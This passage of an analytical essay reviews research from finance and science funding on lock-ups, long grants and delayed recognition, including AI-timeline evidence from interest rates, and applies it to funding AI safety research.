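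In *Open-end Organizational Structures and Limits to Arbitrage*, Giannetti and Kahraman used fire sales to study what managers bought. In a fire sale, a mutual fund that is losing investors has to sell shares quickly, which drives the price down. The price typically takes about two years to recover. Buying such shares had a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 0.05 over three months and 1.95 over 24 months. A manager who bought them was likely to be right eventually but could easily look wrong for several quarters.

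The sample covered 436 closed-end funds and 1,196 open-end funds from 2004 to 2014. In the quarter after a fire sale, closed-end funds added to their holdings of the affected shares in 65 percent of cases, while open-end funds did so in 17 percent. The difference was smaller among hedge funds, where those with strict limits on withdrawals bought in 57 percent of cases and those with loose limits in 39 percent.

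Giannetti and Kahraman found that managers who ran both types of fund bought more fire-sale shares for their closed-end funds, so the difference isn't just that closed-end funds attract better managers. The two types behaved alike when shares fell because funds under no pressure had chosen to sell, which means closed-end funds weren't just buying whatever had fallen. Among open-end funds, managers with long tenures bought more of the fire-sale shares, which fits Shleifer and Vishny's expectation that investors react less to losses under a manager they know. Together, these results are good evidence that stable money changes what managers are willing to do.

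Stable money can also prolong a mistake. *Outsized Arbitrage* (Makarov, 2020) models a manager with unlimited money whose backers check the value of his holdings along the way. If the market is small, his purchases raise the price and make his earlier purchases look better. The more he owns, the more he gains by propping up the price, until he is buying above the true value. Makarov compares this to the "London Whale", a JPMorgan Chase trader who built up credit derivatives with a face value of more than $150 billion between January 2011 and March 2012. Other traders bet against him but could not move the price, and the bank lost $6.2 billion. In the model, this problem disappears if the manager cares only about the final result, so ample money is most dangerous when backers frequently check a number the manager can influence.

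### Why investors want payment for a lock-up

Most lock-ups are short, which is puzzling if they help. *Hedge funds, signaling, and optimal lockups* (Linnainmaa and Moreira, 2018) explains this with a model in which the good trade is a bet on a crash. The trade costs 2.5 percent a year to hold and gains 15 percent when a crash comes, about once every two years, so it earns 5 percent a year on average. Unskilled managers underestimate the danger and take the other side, so they collect 2.5 percent a year and look skilled until a crash comes.

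Investors see only a manager's returns. They use these to estimate the chance that the manager is skilled, and they leave when that estimate falls too low. A skilled manager can keep them by doing what unskilled managers do. In one illustration, she could expect to earn 16.25 percent a year if she bet on the crash as heavily as she wanted. When her investors are close to leaving, she bets against the crash instead and expects to earn only 3.75 percent. She makes the full bet only once investors think she is more than about 65 percent likely to be skilled.

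The investors know that skilled managers try to look good in the short run, so they treat a poor short-run result as stronger evidence of a lack of skill. This gives managers even more reason to avoid one.

A lock-up gives the manager time for the crash to arrive. Linnainmaa and Moreira fitted the model to real hedge funds, of which about 18 percent close in their first year and only 3 percent tie up money for a year or more. Even with the best available lock-up, the average manager of a new fund gives up 146 basis points a year (1.46 percent) to build a reputation, and managers who survive the first year give up 80. These main estimates assume that investors want an extra 1 percent a year for having their money tied up. If they want only half a percent, the loss for new managers falls to 40 basis points or less, because the use of short lock-ups would then suggest that managers had little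 to gain from longer ones.

The model also explains why investors want compensation for accepting a lock-up. If the manager turns out to be bad, they can't leave. If she turns out to be good, other investors compete to give her money, and she can charge more or replace her first investors. The lock-up therefore binds investors mostly when they regret agreeing to it. With the fitted numbers, they want 3.8 percent a year as compensation, close to the low end of what Aragon found in actual returns.

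Ang and Bollen (2008), in *Locked Up by a Lockup*, put a separate price on the right to withdraw, treating it as an option that an investor would use when a fund seemed likely to fail. In their data, a hedge fund had a 50 percent chance of failing within its first six and a half years. They estimated that a two-year lock-up with three months' notice costs an investor about 1.5 percent of the original investment. If the manager can also suspend withdrawals at will, the cost rises to between 5 and 15 percent. Investors should therefore mind a fixed lock-up much less than a manager's power to suspend withdrawals when the fund is doing badly.

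Managers with excellent reputations have little use for a lock-up, since their investors will stay anyway. Little-known managers would benefit most, but investors are most afraid of being stuck with them. Linnainmaa and Moreira describe one exception, a manager with a 35 percent chance of being skilled who could raise money for a fund with a three-month lock-up but not for a fully open one. Investors expect her to waste so much of the open fund's return on looking good that they prefer to give up the right to leave. In Stein's model, by contrast, managers attract money by making it easy to leave.

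A new AI safety group is like the little-known manager because it would gain the most from a long grant and have the most trouble getting one. But donors have less reason than investors to ask for compensation. If an unknown group turns out to be excellent and other donors start funding it, the first donor loses nothing, because the new money pays for work that donor wanted done. The first donor's remaining risk is being committed to funding a bad group.

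### Tiger, Berkshire and Burry

Julian Robertson's firm, Tiger Management, lost its investors shortly before events proved it right. In a closing letter that CNNMoney (2000) published, Robertson wrote that the Tiger funds had grown from $8.8 million in May 1980 to $21 billion by August 1998, returning 31.7 percent a year after fees. At that rate, the original $8.8 million would have become only about $1.25 billion, so most of the $21 billion must have come from money that investors added later, attracted by the results.

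Then, in 1998, Tiger lost heavily on the Japanese yen and investors began to leave, according to Robertson's obituary in Fortune (2022). His funds also held cheap shares in older companies while other investors favored technology. Investors withdrew $7.7 billion, and by March 2000 about $6 billion was left. A client memo from Oaktree Capital (2000) gives a fall from $22.8 billion to $5.2 billion. By Robertson's figures, about half of the decline came from losses and half from withdrawals. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, that corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly 2, well above the 1.2 in their example.

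On 30 March 2000 Robertson announced that he was closing all six funds. He warned that enthusiasm for technology shares was creating "a pyramid destined for collapse" (Martinson, 2000, *Tiger predicts hi-tech collapse*). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had peaked at 5,049 less than three weeks earlier, and by October 2002 it had fallen by more than three quarters. Still, his investors had reason to doubt him. They had watched him lose a great deal on the yen, and no later recovery proved him right about that bet.

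Many of Robertson's competitors avoided his problem by joining the boom. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the holdings that hedge funds had to report to American regulators. Hedge funds as a group raised their technology holdings from 16 to 29 percent in one quarter, just before those shares almost doubled. At the peak, the funds had 31 percent of their share portfolios in expensive technology stocks, which made up 21 percent of the market. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran investments for George Soros, had bet against internet shares in early 1999, before this increase, and later said "we were too early". He then bought technology shares as well, lost heavily when prices fell in the spring of 2000, and left Soros that April.

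Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, also avoided technology shares and looked foolish. In 1999 its share price fell 19.9 percent while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 21 percent. Between mid-1998 and March 2000 the shares lost about half their value. Buffett told shareholders that 1999 was the worst year of his tenure, in absolute terms and compared with the index. But Stein noted that Buffett's shareholders could not withdraw money, so Berkshire kept its investments. From the start of 2000 to the end of 2002, its shares gained about 30 percent while the index lost about 38 percent. Unlike a fund such as Tiger, Berkshire also owned insurers and other businesses that brought in cash.

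In *The Big Short* (2010), Michael Lewis describes how Michael Burry stopped investors from withdrawing money he had bet against risky American mortgages. Burry's fund, Scion Capital, started buying credit default swaps on bonds backed by these mortgages in 2005. Like insurance, a swap requires the buyer to pay a regular premium and provides a large payment if the bonds fail. In 2006 Scion lost 18.4 percent while the S&P 500 rose by more than 10 percent, and investors asked for their money back. Burry moved the swaps into a "side pocket", a separate account from which investors could not withdraw, and some threatened to sue. The mortgage bonds collapsed in 2007. From its start in November 2000 to June 2008, Scion returned 489 percent after fees, compared with just under 3 percent for the index. Burry closed the fund in 2008.

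The side pocket saved the bet, but creating it was a use of the kind of power that Ang and Bollen found so costly to investors. Scion's investors in 2006 could not know whether Burry was protecting them from their own impatience or trapping them in a mistake, because a manager who was wrong about mortgages would have had the same reasons to create a side pocket.

In 2025 Burry chose instead to return his investors' money, telling them in a letter dated 27 October that his valuations of securities had been out of step with the market for some time. A regulatory filing showed that at the end of September his later firm, Scion Asset Management, held options that would gain value if shares in the chip maker Nvidia and the software company Palantir fell. The options covered about $1.1 billion of shares but cost far less. In November he started a paid newsletter, *Cassandra Unchained*, in which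 he argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming that AI chips would stay useful for too long. Subscribers who lose patience can cancel, but they cannot force him to close a position. He was betting against the price of AI companies, which is compatible with thinking AI either harmless or very dangerous.

All three men are famous because they were right about something large. Managers who bet against technology shares in 1996 or American housing in 2003 and closed a year or two later are not famous, and neither are those who trapped their investors in a bet that never paid. In Linnainmaa and Moreira's simulation, when investors think a manager is as likely to be skilled as not, 13 percent of skilled managers lose their funds within a year through bad luck. The histories illustrate how stable money can rescue a correct bet, but not how often waiting is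 profitable. The studies of hundreds of funds are a better guide to that, though even they leave out funds that never reported to a database.

### Interest rates and AI timelines

Financial markets may also provide evidence about AI itself. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in a post, *AGI and the EMH*, that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what people know.) They defined transformative AI as technology that would either make the economy grow at an unprecedented rate or kill everyone. They later developed the argument into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*.

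They argue that people have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. In both cases they save less and borrow more, which pushes up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Long-term real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go very well or very badly. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

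A standard formula in economics expresses the same idea:

r = ρ + γ × g + x

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and γ equal to 1, the rate is 3 percent. If growth rose to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent.

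Low rates are therefore hard to reconcile with a general belief that such growth is close, but they are much weaker evidence against a moderate probability of it. The price of a 30-year bond is an average over the futures that investors think possible, and ordinary futures dominate that average because the bond is worth most to its owner in them. The table applies the formula to a case in which growth may jump to 30 percent a year after 20 years and a case in which humanity may die out before the bond matures.

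| Chance that investors give the event | 30-year real yield if the event is explosive growth | 30-year real yield if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 10.7% |

Markets would look very different today if investors were almost sure of either outcome. It would be hard to tell from yields whether investors saw a 10 percent chance of extinction or had never considered it, because that belief would move yields by only about a third of a percentage point, and they often move that much for other reasons. Many people who work on AI safety think a 10 percent chance is ample reason to act.

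Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supported the theory with data from many countries showing that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. They also cited older research by the economist Joel Slemrod that linked fear of nuclear war to lower saving. This evidence comes from ordinary differences in growth and from fear of a war that did not happen, so applying it to growth of 30 percent is a long extrapolation. The effect on rates also depends on who receives the gains, because workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down.

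A common objection is that the market may be wrong because too few traders believe in transformative AI to correct the price. The US government owes tens of trillions of dollars, and the price of that debt depends on central banks, pension funds and ordinary savers, few of whom have an opinion about machine superintelligence. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answered that a trader who correctly expects transformative AI doesn't have to wait for it to arrive, since she profits as soon as other investors change their minds. Suppose she sells short a 30-year inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment at the end and yields 2.5 percent. If the yield rises to 5 percent, she gains about half of what she sold the bond for, because its price falls by about half.

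But she may have to wait a long time, and she can lose a great deal first. If the yield falls to 1.5 percent, the price rises by 34 percent and her lender demands more cash, as the Frankfurt exchange did. A recession could cause such a fall without anyone changing their mind about AI. Shleifer and Vishny expected traders to avoid this kind of bet, and Dow and Gorton's traders would not make it until the date was near. The trade is possible, so anyone with short AI timelines should wonder why more people don't make it, but it is too risky to guarantee that the price is right.

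Real rates have risen since the argument first appeared. Inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds yielded about 1.5 percent in early 2023 and about 2.5 percent in late 2025. If AI were the only cause, then under the formula this rise would mean that the chance of transformative AI had gone from zero to about one in four. However, large government deficits, tighter monetary policy and heavy borrowing to build data centres also raise real rates. A company may borrow to build data centres because it expects good profits from AI, without expecting AI to be transformative.

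In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the framework of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, that means investors came to expect slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. There were few releases, and other news arrived in the same weeks, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that real rates have risen since 2023 because investors gradually accepted short timelines. In 2026 the interest-rate argument is still a reasonable account of what most investors believe. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because few of them have studied the question and those who disagree have no safe way to bet against them.

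### Why nobody can collect on a catastrophe

Burry could collect because banks, courts and money survived the crash he had bet on. Even then, the insurer AIG, which had sold swaps on mortgage bonds on a huge scale, paid its buyers in full only because the US government rescued it in September 2008. A bet on a larger disaster is more likely to go unpaid, because the disaster that makes the bet correct may also ruin whoever owes the money.

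Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, cannot directly measure the risk of human extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless however likely extinction is, because nobody will be there to spend the dollar. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives is worth as much to its owner as a dollar promised for certain, because it fails to pay only if nobody is left to spend the money. Neither price therefore shows how likely traders think extinction is.

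Someone who expects the world to end can still profit from a bet on it if they are paid first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If the world survives, Yudkowsky will in effect have taken a 13-year loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2 percent above inflation, he would owe about $129, so the bet is worth taking if the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 is above about 35 percent.

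A deal like the one between Caplan and Yudkowsky would be hard to make with large sums. Caplan had to trust Yudkowsky to pay in 2030, but a bank would ask for collateral, such as a house or shares. Someone who already owns these could sell them instead of borrowing. Someone who spends a loan on safety research has no asset left to show the lender, and must repay the debt if the research works and the world survives.

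## Evidence from experiments and comparisons in science funding

Science is a closer comparison for AI safety research than finance, because research funders don't expect their money back and often wait years to learn what they paid for. The best evidence from economists suggests that scientists do better work when they don't lose their funding after an early failure, although that evidence comes from settings where somebody could eventually recognise a success.

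### Paying people to try something new

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an employer who wants a worker to try new methods. In each of two periods, the worker can use a conventional method, try a new one, or shirk. The new method is less likely than the conventional one to succeed at first, but if it does, it is probably better.

Suppose the conventional method works half the time, while the new method is equally likely to work 90 percent of the time or never. A first attempt with the new method has a 45 percent chance of success. A worker who always uses the conventional method can expect one success over two periods. A worker who tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds and otherwise switches to the conventional method can expect 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 1.13 successes. The new method is therefore worth trying, even though the first attempt will probably fail.

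The employer cannot see which method the worker uses and can pay only for results. In this example, the two workers would value a $1 bonus as follows.

| The employer pays $1 for | Average value if the worker always uses the conventional method | Average value if the worker tries the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first period | 50 cents | 45 cents |
| Failure in the first period | 50 cents | 55 cents |
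| Success in both periods | 25 cents | 40.5 cents |

A bonus for early success encourages the worker to keep to the established method, while a bonus for two successes in a row strongly favours the new one. Manso showed that the cheapest contract that gets the worker to try the new method pays nothing for early success and rewards later success. Under this contract, a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best contract may even pay for early failure, because failure is good evidence that the worker tried something new. But a worker who shirks fails most often, so the contract still needs a large reward for late success.

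The employer also has to commit to these terms. After an early failure, it may be cheaper to dismiss the worker, and a worker who expects this has another reason to avoid risk. Manso found that a series of one-period contracts always does worse than the best long contract, and sometimes cannot get the worker to explore at all. But the threat of dismissal is not always harmful, because it also discourages shirking. Much like a long contract, a lock-up protects a fund manager from early dismissal, but in Manso's model this protection works only when combined with a reward for the final result.

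### A test with lemonade stands

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory at a Harvard laboratory. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. There were more than six million combinations. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe for the business district and admitted that he had never tried another location. The school was the best location, but it needed almost the opposite recipe, so someone who moved there without changing much else would lose money at first.

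Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. In three of them, participants earned half of the stand's profits from the last ten rounds and nothing from the first ten. Two of these added a threat to end the game after round ten if profits had fallen below a threshold that participants could reach without leaving the business district. One of those two also promised $2.50 to anyone whose game ended early.

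| Pay scheme | Participants | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | about 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | about 40% |
| Half of late profits | 47 | 82% | over 80% |
| Half of late profits, with threat of termination | 71 | 47% | about 45% |
| Half of late profits, with threat and payoff | 78 | 59% | about 65% |

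Adding the threat of termination almost halved the share of people who found the best location, even though their pay still depended only on late profits. The payoff seems to have reversed part of this drop, but the evidence for that is weaker. The figures in the last column leave out people whose game ended early, who were 18 percent of the group under the plain threat and 27 percent of the group with a payoff. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location at round ten, the benefit of the payoff was small enough to be due to chance.

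People on a fixed wage could also fail without losing money, but they put in less effort than people who earned half of late profits. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 seconds, and 55 percent of them kept careful records, compared with 82 percent. So protecting people from losing money when they failed helped less on its own than when it was combined with a later reward.

People might also take a pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people two of the schemes and assigned each person one of them by die roll. Of those assigned the scheme that paid only for late profits, 69 percent still ended at the school.

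The experiment is good evidence that pay affects how much people explore. It cannot show how often exploring is worthwhile, because Ederer and Manso designed the game so that exploring was worthwhile. Players also saw their profits after every round and finished within about an hour. Huang (2025) registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. In March 2026 the registry listed it as still under way.

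### The Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to change a chosen gene in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it instead, knowing he would lose his funding if he had nothing to show in time. By 1984 he had strong results, and the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had not followed their advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

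Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* and ask what happens when scientists don't have to take Capecchi's gamble. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American organisation that funds "people, not projects". It typically appoints investigators for five years, lets them change direction whenever they like, and gives them detailed advice from leading scientists. It gives those it drops two more years of funding while they look for other support. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project, and simply ends if the reviewers don't renew it.

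The institute was forgiving at its first review. It dropped 15.5 percent of investigators after their first term, and how much they had published made no clear difference to who was dropped. At the second review, it dropped 28 percent of those who remained, and this time their record mattered a great deal. This pattern is close to what Manso's theory recommends.

#### How the comparison worked

The institute chooses scientists who are already outstanding, so comparing them with average scientists would exaggerate the value of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on NIH grants.

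They first estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment, p, from factors such as career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding and earlier highly cited papers. They then weighted each prize winner in proportion to p / (1 − p), so that the weighted group resembled the Hughes investigators. A prize winner with a 50 percent chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent. They left out four investigators whose records had no close match among the prize winners, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment.

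By this method, a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent, of papers among the most cited 5 percent in the life sciences by 55 percent, and of papers among the most cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The last figure is uncertain, because its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 23 to 215 percent. A simpler before-and-after comparison without the weights gives 44 percent, and a comparison that ignores selection gives 162 percent.

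For the first three years after the appointments, the two groups published about equally well. The Hughes investigators moved ahead only after four or five years, so a funder who checked after three would have concluded that the extra freedom achieved nothing.

Azoulay and colleagues also found that Hughes investigators produced 35 percent more "flops", meaning papers that ranked below anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. They took this as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks. But with the weights alone, the investigators' total output was about 26 percent higher and their flops 31 to 37 percent higher, so the share of their papers that flopped rose only slightly. The investigators also moved further from their earlier topics than the prize winners did and worked on newer ones, which is better evidence that their behaviour changed.

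#### What matching cannot rule out

The weights adjust only for what Azoulay and colleagues could measure. If the institute's judges can recognise scientists who are about to do something original, those scientists might have done it without the institute's funding. Azoulay and colleagues thought this unlikely, because similar judges chose the prize winners, but they could not rule it out. Hughes investigators also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. They received this larger budget together with long terms, freedom, expert advice and a gradual phase-out of funding, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a longer grant.

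The science blog Nintil calls the effect "huge, perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the programme could grow much, since it serves a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues also doubted that it could grow much, because detailed advice takes up leading scientists' time and might get worse in a larger programme. An ordinary funder who copies the long grant terms but not the selection or the advice should expect a smaller benefit.

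### How long good work goes unnoticed

Short reviews do less harm if the best work is recognisable early. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tested this on 661,643 papers from 2001. They called a paper novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, as only 11 percent did. They gave more weight to pairs from distant subjects and classed the most novel 1 percent of papers in each field as highly novel.

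Over 15 years, highly novel papers had 57 percent higher odds than ordinary ones of being among the 1 percent most cited in their field, and 15 percent higher odds of being among the least cited 10 percent. For about the first two years, they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited, and they moved clearly ahead only from the fourth year. An evaluator who counts citations after two years will therefore tend to reject the kind of paper that is most likely to be highly cited in the long run.

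Much of the delay arose because recognition came mainly from other fields. Highly novel papers had no advantage among researchers in their own field, even after 15 years, but their odds of being a top paper among readers in other fields were 95 percent higher. For example, a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann described a microscope that repeatedly photographs a block of tissue and shaves off a thin slice, which lets researchers trace connections between nerve cells. The paper did not reach the top 1 percent in biology until 2012.

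Even so, novelty alone is a poor reason to fund something. If an ordinary paper has a 1 percent chance of reaching the top 1 percent, 57 percent higher odds raise that chance to about 1.6 percent, so more than 98 in 100 highly novel papers still don't reach it. Wang and colleagues also studied only funded, published papers, which leaves out work that reviewers rejected at the proposal stage. They cite a study in which evaluators systematically gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

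Some papers wait much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for "sleeping beauties", which attract few citations for years and then suddenly many. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and measured how far the paper fell below that line each year:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

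Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the peak. If citations rise steadily, B is 0. A paper with no citations until year 10, when it receives ten, scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45.

Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. Many sleeping beauties became influential more than 50 years after publication. One was the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete, so even a famous author's work can come too early. Papers on the same topic often took off together, which suggests that researchers in the field had not been ready for the topic before.

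Chance explains some of these cases. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, a simulation of scientists who choose citations partly at random can produce a paper that goes unnoticed for ten years and then becomes widely cited. Chance probably does not explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled citations among physics papers, the highest score for delayed recognition was 30, while one real paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

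These histories start from papers that eventually succeeded, but a funder has to judge papers that nobody has noticed yet, most of which will stay unnoticed. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, recalls his earlier finding that a deeply neglected paper's chance of taking off falls rapidly the longer it has been neglected. Five years without recognition is therefore weak evidence against a piece of research, but thirty years is much stronger, even though a few papers recover after that.

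### Longer grants or larger ones

If long grants are so useful, scientists might give up some money to get them. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a representative sample of American academics how hypothetical grants would change their research. They randomly varied each grant's size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years.

Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. One likely reason is that researchers without tenure still have to impress a hiring committee, however patient the funder is. Longer grants and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed, but all these effects were small. Researchers were also very unwilling to accept less money in return for a longer grant.

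People may not use a real grant the way they say they would use a hypothetical one, and a longer grant with the same total budget pays less each year. Still, the survey is a reason not to attribute the Hughes programme's success mainly to its five-year terms. A permanent job might do more for a young researcher than two extra years of project money.

Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* argues that a series of shorter grants with milestones could provide most of the benefits of a long one. A funder could then increase, cut or stop the funding as the work develops, and could set the first milestone two or three years away if the field needs it. This is reasonable when researchers can name a milestone that shows whether they are making progress. Manso's result on one-period contracts implies that it would fail when a conventional method is the safest way to reach the first milestone, because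 the researcher then has a reason to use that method.

### Neural networks in Canada

The best-known case of patient funding in AI began in 2004, when the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit in Toronto, started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto directed it, and its members included Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. They worked on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Most machine learning researchers then preferred other methods, and a student who chose neural networks took a career risk.

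By most accounts, the programme cost only a few hundred thousand Canadian dollars a year in its early years. Members kept their university jobs, and the money mostly paid for meetings, summer schools and some research time. CIFAR supports its programmes for five years at a time and asks outside experts to review them before renewal. It did not require a product or a particular result. But it did not fund every programme indefinitely. In the 1990s it closed its earlier programme on AI and robotics, which had helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987.

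In the 1990s LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs built a neural network that read handwritten amounts on cheques, and banks used it to process a substantial share of American cheques. Neural networks still fell out of favour. So a useful interim product, of the kind Karnofsky wanted from the Singularity Institute, does not guarantee that experts will keep believing in the larger idea.

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh revived interest in networks with many layers by publishing a way to train them one layer at a time. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built a network that won ImageNet, a contest to identify objects in photographs. The five labels it ranked most likely did not include the correct one 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Google bought the three researchers' small company the next year. Bengio,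 Hinton and LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

CIFAR's money clearly went to the right people, but it is harder to judge how much difference it made. The network that won in 2012 depended on more than a million labelled photographs, collected in the United States by a team under Fei-Fei Li, and on fast graphics chips made for video games. It did not use the layer-by-layer method of 2006. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and his colleagues in Switzerland, who were not part of the Canadian programme, had already won image recognition contests with similar networks. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later credited CIFAR with bringing together the group that revived the field. They were in a good position to know, but gratitude for the funding may have influenced their view. The programme probably kept some students in the field and brought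 the breakthrough forward, but without it someone else might have made the breakthrough within a few years.

Whether the bet was good for the world is a separate question. Hinton and Bengio now warn that the technology they developed could threaten humanity.

### Patient programmes that produced little

Other funders were just as patient with ideas that did not work. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason by logic. It spent more than 50 billion yen. The engineers built working computers, but ordinary ones improved so quickly that few companies wanted the project's machines.

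In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, which tried to give a computer common sense by writing down what people know as millions of logical rules. Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023. Cyc found some commercial and government customers, but it never began to learn for itself as Lenat had hoped. The European Union's Human Brain Project started in 2013 to simulate a human brain. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested about its direction in 2014, and its leadership changed. It ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. The project produced brain atlases and useful software, but it did not simulate a human brain.

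In 1990 an observer would have found it difficult to judge whether Lenat or Hinton was right. Both had worked for years on an approach that many colleagues doubted, and both said it needed more scale. Hinton turned out to be right about scale, but Lenat, as far as anyone can tell, was wrong.

The Japanese and European projects committed early to a particular goal, which made it hard to change course. But these cases and CIFAR's, like the stories of Robertson, Buffett and Burry, are famous because of how they ended, so they don't show how often large, rigid programmes fail or whether small, flexible ones like CIFAR's fail less. Calculating a failure rate would require a list of every group that received long support in a given period, drawn up before the results were known. The Hughes comparison comes closest, because it covers nearly everyone the institute appointed in three years, but all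 of those scientists were already successful.

Cost may be a better guide than structure to when funders should be patient. With the money Japan spent on its fifth generation project, a funder could have supported dozens of groups the size of Hinton's for ten years. If only one had succeeded as his did, the others' failures would hardly have mattered. This supports patience with many cheap projects much more than patience with one expensive project.

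### Where the comparison with safety research breaks down

In all of these cases, somebody eventually found out who was right. The lemonade seller saw the profits, the biologist's papers attracted citations, and Hinton's network won a contest that anyone could check. Researchers can test some safety work in a similar way. If a team claims that its method detects hidden goals in an AI system, other researchers can plant such goals in a test system and see whether the method finds them. But a pass shows only that the method works on that system, not whether the danger was real or whether the work reduced it.

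Citations are even less informative. A safety paper may be cited often because the field has grown or because companies find it useful for building products. Another may help prevent a disaster and still attract few citations. The term "delayed recognition" only applies to work that is eventually recognized, and some safety work may never be.

A safety funder can copy parts of the Hughes programme without waiting for conclusive evidence about it. It can choose people rather than projects, forgive an unsuccessful first term, give detailed advice, and phase out funding gradually. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest including reviewers from outside the researcher's field, since outsiders were more likely to use highly novel work.

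The reward for late success is much harder to copy. A donor who will never learn whether the work succeeded cannot credibly promise to pay for success, so the offer is closer to Ederer and Manso's fixed wage. In their experiment, people on a fixed wage found the best location, the school, clearly less often than people who earned a share of late profits. They found it more often than people who earned a share of all profits, but that difference was only marginally significant. Among those on a fixed wage, 65 percent of the people who kept good records ended at the school, compared with 47 percent of the rest. That gap could be chance, but it fits the idea that when a funder cannot reward the result, it matters a lot to find people who would work hard on the problem anyway.

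## Evidence on how people treat warnings that have not come true

A donor who may never see a final result still has to decide, year by year, what to make of the fact that nothing has happened. Some loss of belief is reasonable. Suppose a backer gives even odds that a warner is right. If so, each year brings a 5 percent chance of evidence that everyone can see, such as a serious accident. If the warner is wrong, that evidence never comes. Ten quiet years then have a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, if the warner is right, and are certain if the warner is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the backer's new belief:

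0.599 / (0.599 + 1) = 0.37

So belief should fall from 50 to about 37 percent. If the warning had implied a 20 percent chance a year, belief should fall to about 10 percent over the same ten years.

| What the warning implies, if it is right | Belief after 1 quiet year | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of visible evidence a year | 50% | 49% | 47% | 45% |
| 5% a year | 49% | 44% | 37% | 26% |
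| 20% a year | 44% | 25% | 10% | 1% |
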